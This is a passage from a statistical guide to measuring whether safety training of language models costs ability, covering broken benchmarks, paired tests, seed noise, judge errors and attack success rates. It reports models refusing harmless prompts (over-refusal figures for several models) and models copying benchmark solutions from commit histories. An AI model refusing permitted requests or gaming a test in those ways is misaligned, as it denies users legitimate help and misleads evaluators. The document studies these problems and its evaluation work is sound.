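OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the overall share of broken tasks at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because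 some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

It is tempting to think that these defects don't matter in a comparison, since all three models face the same ones. But they can distort the difference between models in several ways:

- Impossible tasks shrink it. If no model can pass 30% of the tasks, a fall from 60% to 50% on the sound ones appears as a fall from 42% to 35%.
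- Tests that check too little can pass incomplete work, so a model that has become careless may keep its score.
- Contaminated tasks can mix up memory and skill. A retrained model might forget a function name that it had memorised and lose the point, even though it programs as well as before. It might also remember the fix and keep the point after its programming has got worse.

A developer should therefore search for published audits before choosing a benchmark and remove any tasks found to be broken. The developer has to finalise the list of removals before anyone sees the scores. For coding, a few hundred unpublished problems written in-house may be more useful than a famous benchmark.

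### What to hold fixed

Scores can move by several points when the model stays the same and only the testing set-up changes. The following settings should be identical for every model in the comparison:

- The harness, which is the software that runs the benchmark, and its version. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the reasoning model s1.1-7B on AIME'24 with two harnesses and got 22.2% and 17.7%. Another model got 26.6% with both.
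- The prompt template, including any worked examples and the markers that the model expects around a user's message. Instruction-tuned models did worse in the same study when the researchers left the template out.
- The answer extraction rule, which finds the final answer in the model's text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty take the last number in the response. Under that rule, a model that gives the right answer and then adds a remark with another number in it gets no credit.
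- The decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. Changing the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, moved scores by up to 15 points in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.
- The token limit. If retraining makes answers longer, more of them will hit the limit and count as wrong, so the developer should also record how many were cut off.
- The numerical precision, meaning how many bits the computer uses for each number.
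- The hardware and batch size, including the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs).

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model separately, which makes sense for ranking unrelated models. When a regularised model will replace the original in a product, the product's settings are a better choice, because users will get those settings whether or not they suit the new model.

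The last two items on the list matter even under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware and on how many prompts the computer processes at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran their plain fine-tuned model on 256 GSM8K questions, once with each prompt alone and once in batches of 32, and 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere.

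Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how the accuracy of four models varied across 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model's accuracy was 9.15 points on AIME'24 and 1.04 points on the larger MATH500. In 32-bit precision, the standard deviations were zero and 0.12 points. The effect was smaller for models that don't write long chains of thought, at under two points on AIME'24 and under one on MATH500.

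Switching between two 16-bit formats can also change the output on identical hardware, as Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Running everything in 32-bit precision removes most of the problem but needs roughly twice the memory and computation. A developer without the resources for that should at least use the same machine type, 16-bit format and batch size throughout.

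### Rerunning the original model

The original model usually has a published score, but it was measured with somebody else's settings, which is a drawback of copying it to save some computing time. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings used for 21 reasoning models' published AIME'24 results. Among those with known settings, temperatures range from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of attempts per question from 1 to 64.

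When a group of small models was rerun under one set of conditions, many scored well below their published results. The published gains for the OpenRS models were 10% to 15% on several maths tests. In the rerun, one OpenRS model scored 28.9% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the model it was built from.

Suppose the original model in the invented example had a published score of 72.0%, obtained with a more helpful prompt. A developer using that figure would report a total loss of 5.0 points instead of 3.0, and would attribute 3.5 points of that loss to fine-tuning instead of 1.5. The estimated loss from the penalty would stay at 1.5 points, because it depends only on the two retrained models. If the original model's published score were 67.0% instead, the regularised model would seem to have lost nothing.

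The published score is still useful for checking the evaluation setup. If the rerun scores ten points lower, the likely cause is a wrong template, a token limit that is too low or a faulty extraction rule, and the developer should fix that before scoring the other models.

### Saving every answer

Each run should produce a file with one row per question, containing the exact prompt, the model's full response, the extracted answer, the score and the number of tokens. The same file should include the settings and the training seed.

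Averages alone can't show how two models differ. In the invented example, the regularised model has 60 fewer correct answers than the original. It might have lost 60 and gained none, or lost 260 and gained 200. The 3.0-point drop is much stronger evidence of a real loss in the first case, with 60 flips, than in the second, with 460. A paired test requires a record of which questions flipped, which can't be recovered from two percentages.

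With the full responses, the developer can also correct mistakes without running the models again. If the extraction rule misses answers written as fractions, the developer can apply a new rule to the old text. If an audit finds broken questions, the developer can drop them and recalculate all 13 scores in minutes.

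## Deciding whether a drop is real

In the invented example, the plain fine-tuned model answered 1,370 of the 2,000 questions correctly and the regularised model answered 1,340. The penalty may have caused this 1.5-point drop, or the drop may be due to chance in which questions the benchmark contains.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample from all the questions of its kind that somebody could have written. A different 2,000 questions would give the same model a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures this variation with the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score on one sample and the score over all such questions. With right-or-wrong marking, a model that scores p on n questions has

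standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives standard errors of 1.04 points for the plain model and 1.05 for the regularised one. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so the intervals overlap a lot, running from about 66.5% to 70.5% for the plain model and from about 64.9% to 69.1% for the regularised one. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.04² + 1.05²) = 1.48 points, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −1.4 to 4.4 points. Based on this calculation alone, the drop could easily be chance.

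The two scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. If the sample contains unusually many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap barely changes. The textbook formula counts this shared variation twice, although most of it should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores question by question. Let d be 1 if only the plain model is right, −1 if only the regularised model is right, and 0 if they agree. The paired standard error is

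standard error = √(variance of d / n)

where the variance is the sum of the squared distances of d from its average, divided by n − 1. To use it, the developer needs to know where the models disagree. Suppose the saved answers give these counts:

| | Regularised right | Regularised wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain right | 1,260 | 110 |
| Plain wrong | 80 | 550 |

The models' scores differ on 190 questions, a flip rate of 9.5%. The variance of d is the flip rate minus the square of the drop, or 0.095 − 0.015², so the paired standard error is 0.69 points. The 95% interval for the drop is now about 0.15 to 2.85 points, which narrowly excludes zero.

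### Comparing the flips with a fair coin

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 1,810 questions on which the models agree. Call the questions that only the baseline gets right b, and those that only the other model gets right c. If the two models are equally good, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one:

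p = probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin

Here b is 110 and c is 80. A fair coin gives 110 or more heads in 190 tosses about 2% of the time. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the developer can treat the drop as real. The independent-scores calculation would have given a p-value of about 0.16.

With b = 230 and c = 200, the regularised model would still be 30 answers behind, but p would be about 0.08.

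The test is one-sided, so it checks only for a loss. This makes it more sensitive to losses than a two-sided test, but the developer has to choose it before seeing which model scored higher.

### What the test found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues built their version of the test for models compressed to reduce running costs, usually by storing numbers in fewer bits. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions. To measure harmless noise, they first repeated the identical command, then changed the serving software, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU. Rounding differences alone flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores each time, and the test correctly flagged none of these runs. In the identical rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on competition maths, where 162 answers went from right to wrong and 166 from wrong to right.

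In another test, storing part of the model's working memory in 8 bits instead of 16 made 1,241 right answers wrong and 1,042 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. With 25,282 questions, even a drop this small, which few people would worry about, had a p-value of 0.000017.

The coin argument applies to any two models that answer the same questions, including retrained ones. But retraining may flip more answers than compression, which would make a given drop harder to detect. The nearest case in the study is a Llama model that its makers pruned and then trained further. 21% of its scores flipped, and it lost 2.6 points.

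Changing only the training seed can flip some of a model's answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the five accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs typically disagreed on 5.2% of the answers.

### Grouped questions and repeated answers

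Both calculations assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. In many reading tests, several questions refer to the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Pairs of questions that differ in one digit or one negation have the same problem.

Miller's correction first adds up the deviations within each group, so that errors in the same direction reinforce each other:

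standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of (d − average d) within the group)²)

Suppose the 2,000 questions came from 500 passages with four questions each. In the worst case, d is the same for all four questions on a passage, and the paired standard error doubles to 1.38 points. The 1.5-point drop could then easily be due to chance. If the answers within a passage were unrelated, the correction would barely change the standard error.

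Real benchmarks vary between these extremes. When Miller applied the correction to single models' scores, it multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it multiplied the standard error by only 1.10. The correction could be larger or smaller for a difference between two models.

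When a model picks its tokens partly at random, its score changes from one evaluation run to the next, even though its weights stay the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in their scores, with the largest on benchmarks of 30 or 40 questions. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the randomness from the answers, but not the randomness from which questions were chosen. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

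The mistake to avoid is counting ten answers to one question as ten questions. Kübler and colleagues point out that if every repeat gave the same b and c, the p-value could become as small as anyone liked without any new evidence. They average the answers to each question first, then use a permutation test:

1. Compute the average difference between the two models across all questions.
2. Reverse the sign of each question's difference at random, as if swapping the two models' scores on that question.
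3. Recompute the average difference, and repeat the process many thousands of times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of these shuffled averages that are at least as large as the real one, after adding 1 to both counts so that the result is never exactly zero.

For grouped questions, a developer can reverse the signs of a whole group together.

### Failing to find a drop is not proof of safety

Suppose the developer had run only 400 of the questions, and the regularised model had lost 22 answers and gained 16. The drop would still be 1.5 points, but p would be about 0.21. The developer could truthfully report no significant loss, although the data would be compatible with a loss of up to 4 points.

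*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can occur either when two methods are equally good or when there is too little data to tell them apart. Singh (2026) makes the same point in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* by distinguishing detection from certification.

To show that a model is good enough, the developer has to reverse the burden of proof:

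1. Before anyone sees the scores, fix the acceptable-loss margin, the largest drop that would be tolerable.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true drop, which is the measured drop plus 1.645 paired standard errors. This is a one-sided 95% bound.
3. Accept the model only if the upper bound is below the margin.

With a margin of 2 points, the regularised model in the example fails, because the upper bound on its drop is 1.5 + 1.645 × 0.69 = 2.6 points. The measured drop of 1.5 points is within the margin, but the developer can't rule out a true drop of more than 2 points.

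A model can also have a detectable drop and still pass. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a similar result for a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean. McNemar tests found a difference between the languages for four models, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin. The researchers call this "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". They chose that margin to match the benchmark's difficulty levels, but it would be much too wide for judging a general loss of ability.

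The two tests together give four possible results:

| McNemar test finds a drop | Upper bound is below the margin | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | There is a loss, but it is tolerable |
| Yes | No | There is a loss, and it may be too large |
| No | Yes | Any loss is tolerable |
| No | No | There is too little evidence to decide |

Developers have to choose the margin themselves, because no formula supplies it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets it at 2 points of accuracy in advance, but advises a smaller margin when wrong actions have serious consequences. Developers might base it on how many extra errors users or support staff could handle. Choosing the margin in advance matters at least as much as its size, because a developer who has already seen an upper bound of 2.6 can easily find reasons for a margin of 3. Singh examined 16 published claims that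 compressed models matched their originals, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

### How many questions are enough

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a drop that really exists. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for it, which can be turned around to find the number of questions. The test detects a drop when the measured value exceeds about 1.645 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.49 in all. For small drops, the standard error is roughly √(flip rate/N). Squaring 2.49 and rearranging gives

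N ≈ 6.2 × flip rate / drop²

with the drop as a fraction, so that one point is 0.01.

| Flip rate | Half-point drop | 1-point drop | 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 775 |
| 10% | 24,800 | 6,200 | 1,550 |
| 20% | 49,600 | 12,400 | 3,100 |

Halving the drop quadruples the number of questions needed. If the true drop from the penalty in the example is 1.5 points, the developer needed about 2,600 questions for 80% power. With 2,000, the chance of detecting the drop was about 70%. On the 30 questions of AIME'24, at a flip rate of 20%, the test could reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more. Miller's own formula is for a two-sided test, so its constant is about 7.8 instead of 6.2.

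The developer can estimate the flip rate from the first pair of runs. Across 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, Singh reports a median rate of 12% overall, 14% on MMLU, 7.7% on GSM8K and 4.8% on GPQA. GPQA needs fewer questions than MMLU for the same precision because fewer of its answers change, even though it is a harder test.

The formula also works for the acceptable-loss test if you replace the drop with the margin minus the true drop. With a 2-point margin and the flip rate of 9.5%, a test with about 1,500 questions gives a harmless penalty an 80% chance of passing. For a penalty that truly lowers the score by 1.5 points, the same chance requires about 23,600 questions, because its true drop is only half a point below the margin.

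Singh uses essentially this formula for a two-sided test, in which a model must be neither much worse nor much better than the original. The formula gives that test a power of about 60%, not the stated 80%, because an error in either direction can cause a failure. The one-sided test described here does have 80% power.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computing time by dropping questions that rarely flip. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and the marks for 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never changed. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips under one kind of compression and 89% under another.

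This seems riskier for retrained models. The discarded questions include all those the original model always got right, and fine-tuning may damage the abilities they test. The shortened benchmark would also exaggerate the drop in percentage points, so a margin set for the full benchmark would no longer apply.

### One checkpoint or the whole method

The McNemar result supports the claim that this regularised model is worse than this plain model on questions of this kind. It doesn't establish that the penalty generally lowers scores, because other training seeds would have produced different weights. A developer deciding whether to release the regularised model can use the same test to compare it with the original.

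Suppose the developer repeats both versions with three seeds:

| Seed | Plain | Regularised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 68.6 | 67.5 | 1.0 |

The standard deviation is 0.70 points for the three plain runs and 0.76 for the three regularised ones, so the standard error of the average gap is √(0.70²/3 + 0.76²/3) = 0.6 points. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −0.6 to 2.7 points and includes zero, so there is not enough evidence that the penalty does any harm.

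The developer could instead compare the runs that share a seed. The three gaps are quite similar, so their mean has a standard error of only 0.24 points, and a one-sided test gives p of about 0.025. Relying on this result would be misleading, though, because the spread is estimated from just three numbers, and all three gaps would be positive one time in eight even if there were no real difference. When two reasonable analyses disagree like this, the developer should train more seeds rather than choose the analysis with the better result.

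The number of seeds needed depends on how much the scores vary. By the same reasoning as for questions, each version needs roughly 12.4 × (standard deviation/gap)² seeds. For a 1-point gap and the standard deviation in this example, that is about seven seeds per version, or eight after allowing for the small sample.

Measured seed noise is sometimes much larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so formatting may explain part of its lower score.

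They calculated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 seeds per version to detect a 6.3-point effect with 90% power, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Other studies report less variation. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), LoRA runs on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points across three seeds on four tasks, including GSM8K. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% on a trivia test after three reinforcement learning runs. Those runs started from the same partly trained model, so their spread excludes variation from earlier training stages. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the gap between the best and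 worst of three seeds averaged about 2 points for two small models, which is as large as the margin the study used to call two methods equivalent.

Zhou and colleagues found that the noise depends heavily on the task. With RoBERTa-large, the standard deviation ranged from 0.07 points on a large set of paired questions to 18.2 on a small test of logical inference, where some runs probably failed to learn the task at all.

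If the standard deviation across seeds is about 1 point, training three seeds per version can reliably detect only gaps of about 2.5 points or more. Three seeds are still worth training because they can reveal a run that went badly wrong, but they are usually too few to attribute a small drop to the penalty. Adding seeds doesn't make up for a small benchmark, since every run is tested on the same questions.

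### Combining several benchmarks

A developer who tests five benchmarks separately at the 5% level has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results are independent and the models are equally good. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to get a single p-value:

- The pooled test adds up b and c over all the benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the totals. It works best when a small loss affects everything. Large benchmarks dominate it, and a gain on one can hide a loss on another.
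- The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and keeps the highest value. A computer then simulates fair coin tosses for all the benchmarks many times, keeping the highest value each time. The p-value is the share of these simulated maxima at least as large as the observed one. The paper's main text reverses this inequality, but its pseudocode has it right. This test is best at finding damage confined to one benchmark.
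- Fisher's method runs a McNemar test on each benchmark, adds up the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. It compares the result with a chi-square distribution, a standard reference curve, with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. In simulations, its sensitivity was between those of the other two.

The pooled, largest-drop and Fisher tests can disagree. When Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its weights stored in 8 bits, the model lost 577 correct answers and gained 549, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. On GPQA alone, it lost 17 and gained 4. The largest-drop p-value was 0.014 and the Fisher p-value was 0.013.

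Kübler and colleagues flag a model as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 5%, so this model counts as degraded. That rule could in theory raise the false alarm rate to 15%, although the rate in their simulations was lower. Because the result depends so heavily on 21 flips, a sensible next step is to test the model on new science questions.

For a regularised model, the largest-drop test is a good first choice, because safety training has often damaged one ability, such as maths, much more than others. The developer should choose this test before seeing the results, and also report b and c for every benchmark.

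None of these combined tests can show that a model is acceptable on every benchmark. For that, each benchmark has to pass its own acceptable-loss test. Requiring all of them to pass doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad model, but it makes a harmless model more likely to fail. If each of five independent tests has 80% power, a model with no loss anywhere passes all five only about a third of the time. The way to fix this is to use larger benchmarks, which give each test more power.

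### Whether flips alone show damage

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) argues that accuracy can miss important changes in a compressed model. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The flips between right and wrong answers nearly cancel out because near-ties are more common among wrong answers. Compression, like rounding, mostly changes an answer when the model's top choices were nearly tied. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers became right, but enough did to offset most of the losses.

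Dutta and colleagues want developers to report flips and KL divergence alongside accuracy. They found that models with many flips did worse on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nothing meaningful has changed, as in their reruns, so there is no natural level at which flips start to indicate damage. They also consider it arbitrary to call a 2% drop negligible, since a large enough test can show that a much smaller one is real. Their results include two compressed versions of the same Llama model with similar flip rates:

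| Version | Flip rate | Answers lost | Answers gained | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit working memory | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.000017 |

A rule against more than 5% flips would reject both models, though only the second shows a loss of accuracy. The same rule would pass a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama with 4.2% flips, despite its statistically significant drop of 0.3 points.

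Kübler and colleagues have the stronger case on whether a model got worse at a benchmark, because that depends on the direction of the flips, which the number of flips alone doesn't show. But Dutta and colleagues also ask whether a compressed model behaves like the original, as it is meant to. A developer who retrains a model for safety wants some of its behaviour to change, so a high flip rate is less of a warning in that case.

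The MT-Bench result is harder to dismiss because the six benchmarks in the later study don't include open conversation. It suggests that a model can get worse at conversation without its multiple-choice scores falling. The most direct way to check for this is to test conversation rather than infer the damage from flips on other tasks.

Flips can still matter to users who rely on particular answers. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed and original models had identical scores, and in 128 of them the models got different questions right. Reporting b and c next to the drop takes no extra work, and reading the flipped questions can reveal patterns, such as refusals among the lost answers.

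KL divergence is a less reliable substitute for counting flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 802 altered copies of 19 models and counted how often the most probable next token changed. When the researchers compared compression methods reported on different models and texts, the method with the lower KL divergence changed more tokens in 11% of cases. Ranking the methods by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, was wrong in only 1%. A developer who has both models' saved answers can count the flips directly instead.

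## Telling a robustness gain from a general loss of ability

The paired test can show that a regularised model scores lower than the plain one, but not why. The model may have lost ability, or it may have become safer but now refuse harmless benchmark questions. A drop in attack success rate is just as ambiguous, because a model can look safer when it has only become too weak to write a usable harmful answer.

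### What replaced the harmful answers

Suppose the developer in the invented example sends the same harmful requests to both models and sorts the responses by hand.

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Regularised | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The attack success rate fell from 40% to 20%, but refusals rose by only 5 percentage points, while incoherent responses rose by 15. Three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from incoherent responses. If the regularised model had stayed coherent and answered all of the extra 15% of prompts harmfully, its attack success rate would have been 35%.

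These net changes don't show what happened to individual requests. The totals would be the same if the model started refusing 20% of all requests, which it used to answer harmfully, and became incoherent on another 15%, which it used to refuse. The whole drop in harmful answers would then come from new refusals, and the incoherence would be a separate loss on requests the model used to handle well. The developer can tell these cases apart by comparing the two models' saved responses to each request.

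Some defences cause incoherence on purpose. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce meaningless text when it meets an unsafe request. The developer should therefore also count incoherent responses to ordinary open-ended requests. If the rate is 20% there too, the model is damaged, but if it is still 5%, the effect is confined to harmful requests.

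A model can also comply fluently but give a wrong answer. In the same study, human labellers marked a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would not have run. Under this rule, a model that had forgotten how to program but still tried would keep the same score, whereas a judge that looks for useful detail would rate it as safer. Splitting harmful answers into usable and unusable ones helps, because a willing but incompetent model could become dangerous again if somebody restored its skills with more fine-tuning.

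### Refusals on the benchmark

The opposite mistake is to count refusals as lost ability. In the invented benchmark, the regularised model lost 110 questions that the plain model got right and gained 80 that the plain model got wrong. Suppose it lost 20 of the 110 because it refused to answer, and gained 2 of the 80 because the plain model had refused. Then

drop due to refusals = (20 − 2) / 2,000 = 0.9 points

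which leaves 0.6 of the 1.5 points. The remaining flips are 90 losses and 78 gains, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in that direction, about 20% of the time. The evidence for a loss of ability has largely gone, though users would still get fewer answers.

Deleting the refused questions and recalculating both scores leaves a selected set of questions, because models don't refuse at random. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts and treated the remaining wording as a "refusal trigger". The harmless prompts that models refused were closer to these triggers in the models' internal activations than the ones they accepted. On a knowledge test, the refused questions would probably cluster in subjects such as virology and computer security, so you couldn't tell from the remaining questions whether the model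 still knows those subjects.

Refusals can also hide good answers. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which studied cultural knowledge, compared the answer distributions behind refusals with those behind accepted answers. The distributions behind refusals were closer to human data on all three measures.

The 0.9 points measure how much of the drop involved a refusal, but not whether the model would otherwise have answered correctly. To find out, the developer can ask the 20 questions again in a form that doesn't allow refusal, for example by comparing the probabilities the model gives to four listed options. If the model ranks the right option first on 17 of them, its knowledge is mostly intact. A score of 6 would be barely better than the 5 expected from guessing.

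Leaving out the chat template can also hide refusals. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) warns that the usual versions of MMLU and ARC omit the template, so a model might reject most requests in a real conversation and still score well. Running the benchmark with and without the template gives separate scores for what the model knows and what it will tell a user.

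### When incoherence counts as harm

In the invented breakdown, incoherent responses made the model look safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the opposite error. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with about 1 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion, on five harmless datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), GSM8K, ARC, BoolQ (true-or-false questions about short passages), and a set of science questions with written reasoning. They tried four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.

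They then tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections: 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from a larger BeaverTails set, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. They used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, to label each response as harmful or not.

The ARC and BoolQ training answers are only a letter or a word, and some models learned to answer everything in this format. When the researchers asked a Llama model trained on BoolQ for help destroying the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE". Llama Guard marked this as unsafe, as it did many single-character responses from a Qwen model trained on ARC. The table shows results for the two Qwen models, with and without the SafeLoRA correction.

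| Model | Version | ARC accuracy | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | Original | 78.15% | 27.01% |
| | Fine-tuned on ARC | 86.89% | 48.74% |
| | Safest SafeLoRA version | 84.83% | 4.48% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Original | 86.38% | 6.80% |
| | Fine-tuned on ARC | 91.00% | 35.76% |
| | Safest SafeLoRA version | 91.52% | 18.33% |

Taken at face value, Llama Guard's scores show that fine-tuning on school science questions made the larger model five times as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard wrongly scored a lack of ability as a lack of safety. The real change in harmfulness is therefore unknown. The real benefit of SafeLoRA is also unknown, because a correction that restored normal sentences would also remove Llama Guard's false alarms.

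The choice of prompts and judge also affected the result. After training on GSM8K, the 8-billion-weight Llama model was much less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on the 500 BeaverTails prompts. For models trained on Alpaca, the researchers also used SORRY-Bench's own judge, which checks whether a response complies with the request. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe information. For the smallest Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose overall, so the two judges gave opposite results on whether longer training made it safer.

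These models were all fairly small, trained with LoRA and tested in English. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, reported a similar problem, in which seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results.

Formatting failures can also be mistaken for a loss of safety. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,920 clinical safety examples raised its rate of safety violations by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks. The model's clinical reasoning was intact, but it could no longer reliably produce its safety assessments in the required file format. Adding 400 examples of the correct format brought violations below their original level.

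### Comparing models of equal ability

One way to test whether a safety gain comes only from a loss of ability is to weaken the plain model by other means until its benchmark score matches the regularised model's, then compare their attack success rates. The developer could add small random changes to the plain model's weights, store the weights in fewer bits, or use a checkpoint from earlier in training.

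| Penalty strength | Benchmark score | Attack success, regularised | Attack success, weakened plain model with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 68.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Weak | 68.2% | 31% | 39% |
| Medium | 67.0% | 20% | 26% |
| Strong | 60.0% | 8% | 10% |

At the medium strength, attack success is 20 points lower than in the plain model, but weakening the plain model with no penalty applied lowers it by 14 points. The other 6 points are better evidence of robustness. The weak penalty lowers attack success by 9 points, but lost ability doesn't explain 8 of them, and the benchmark score falls by 0.3. A developer who looked only at attack success would choose the strong penalty, where nearly all the apparent gain could come from lost ability.

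A robustness gain is easier to tell from a general loss of ability on a plot of attack success against benchmark score, with one line for models trained with the penalty and one for models trained without it. The penalty improves robustness where its line is clearly below the other, because attack success is lower there at the same benchmark score.

The comparison depends on the two kinds of damage being similar. Random changes to the weights might damage a model's grammar before its knowledge, while the penalty might do the reverse, and a single benchmark score can't show the difference. The developer should also check that the weakened model is incoherent about as often as the regularised model on harmless prompts, and ideally weaken the plain model in two different ways. If the two controls have very different attack success rates, neither gives a good estimate of how weakness alone affects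 attack success.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

The extra refusals in the breakdown are only a gain if the model isn't also refusing more harmless requests. XSTest checks this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, alongside 200 contrasting unsafe prompts. If a model refuses 5% of the safe prompts, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a small increase is hard to detect. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with 80,000 prompts likely to cause over-refusal, about 1,000 of them especially hard. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, so that a model can't do well by agreeing to everything.

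The rates depend on the test as well as the model. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but only 4.22% on XSTest. Across 21 models, they found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance:

| Model | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
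| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Frequent refusals are poor evidence of safety. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and was still far less safe than Qwen, which refused almost none of them. But these models come from different developers. If one developer makes a single model more cautious, its refusals of harmful and harmless prompts may well rise together.

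Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a more cautious model from a more discerning one. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

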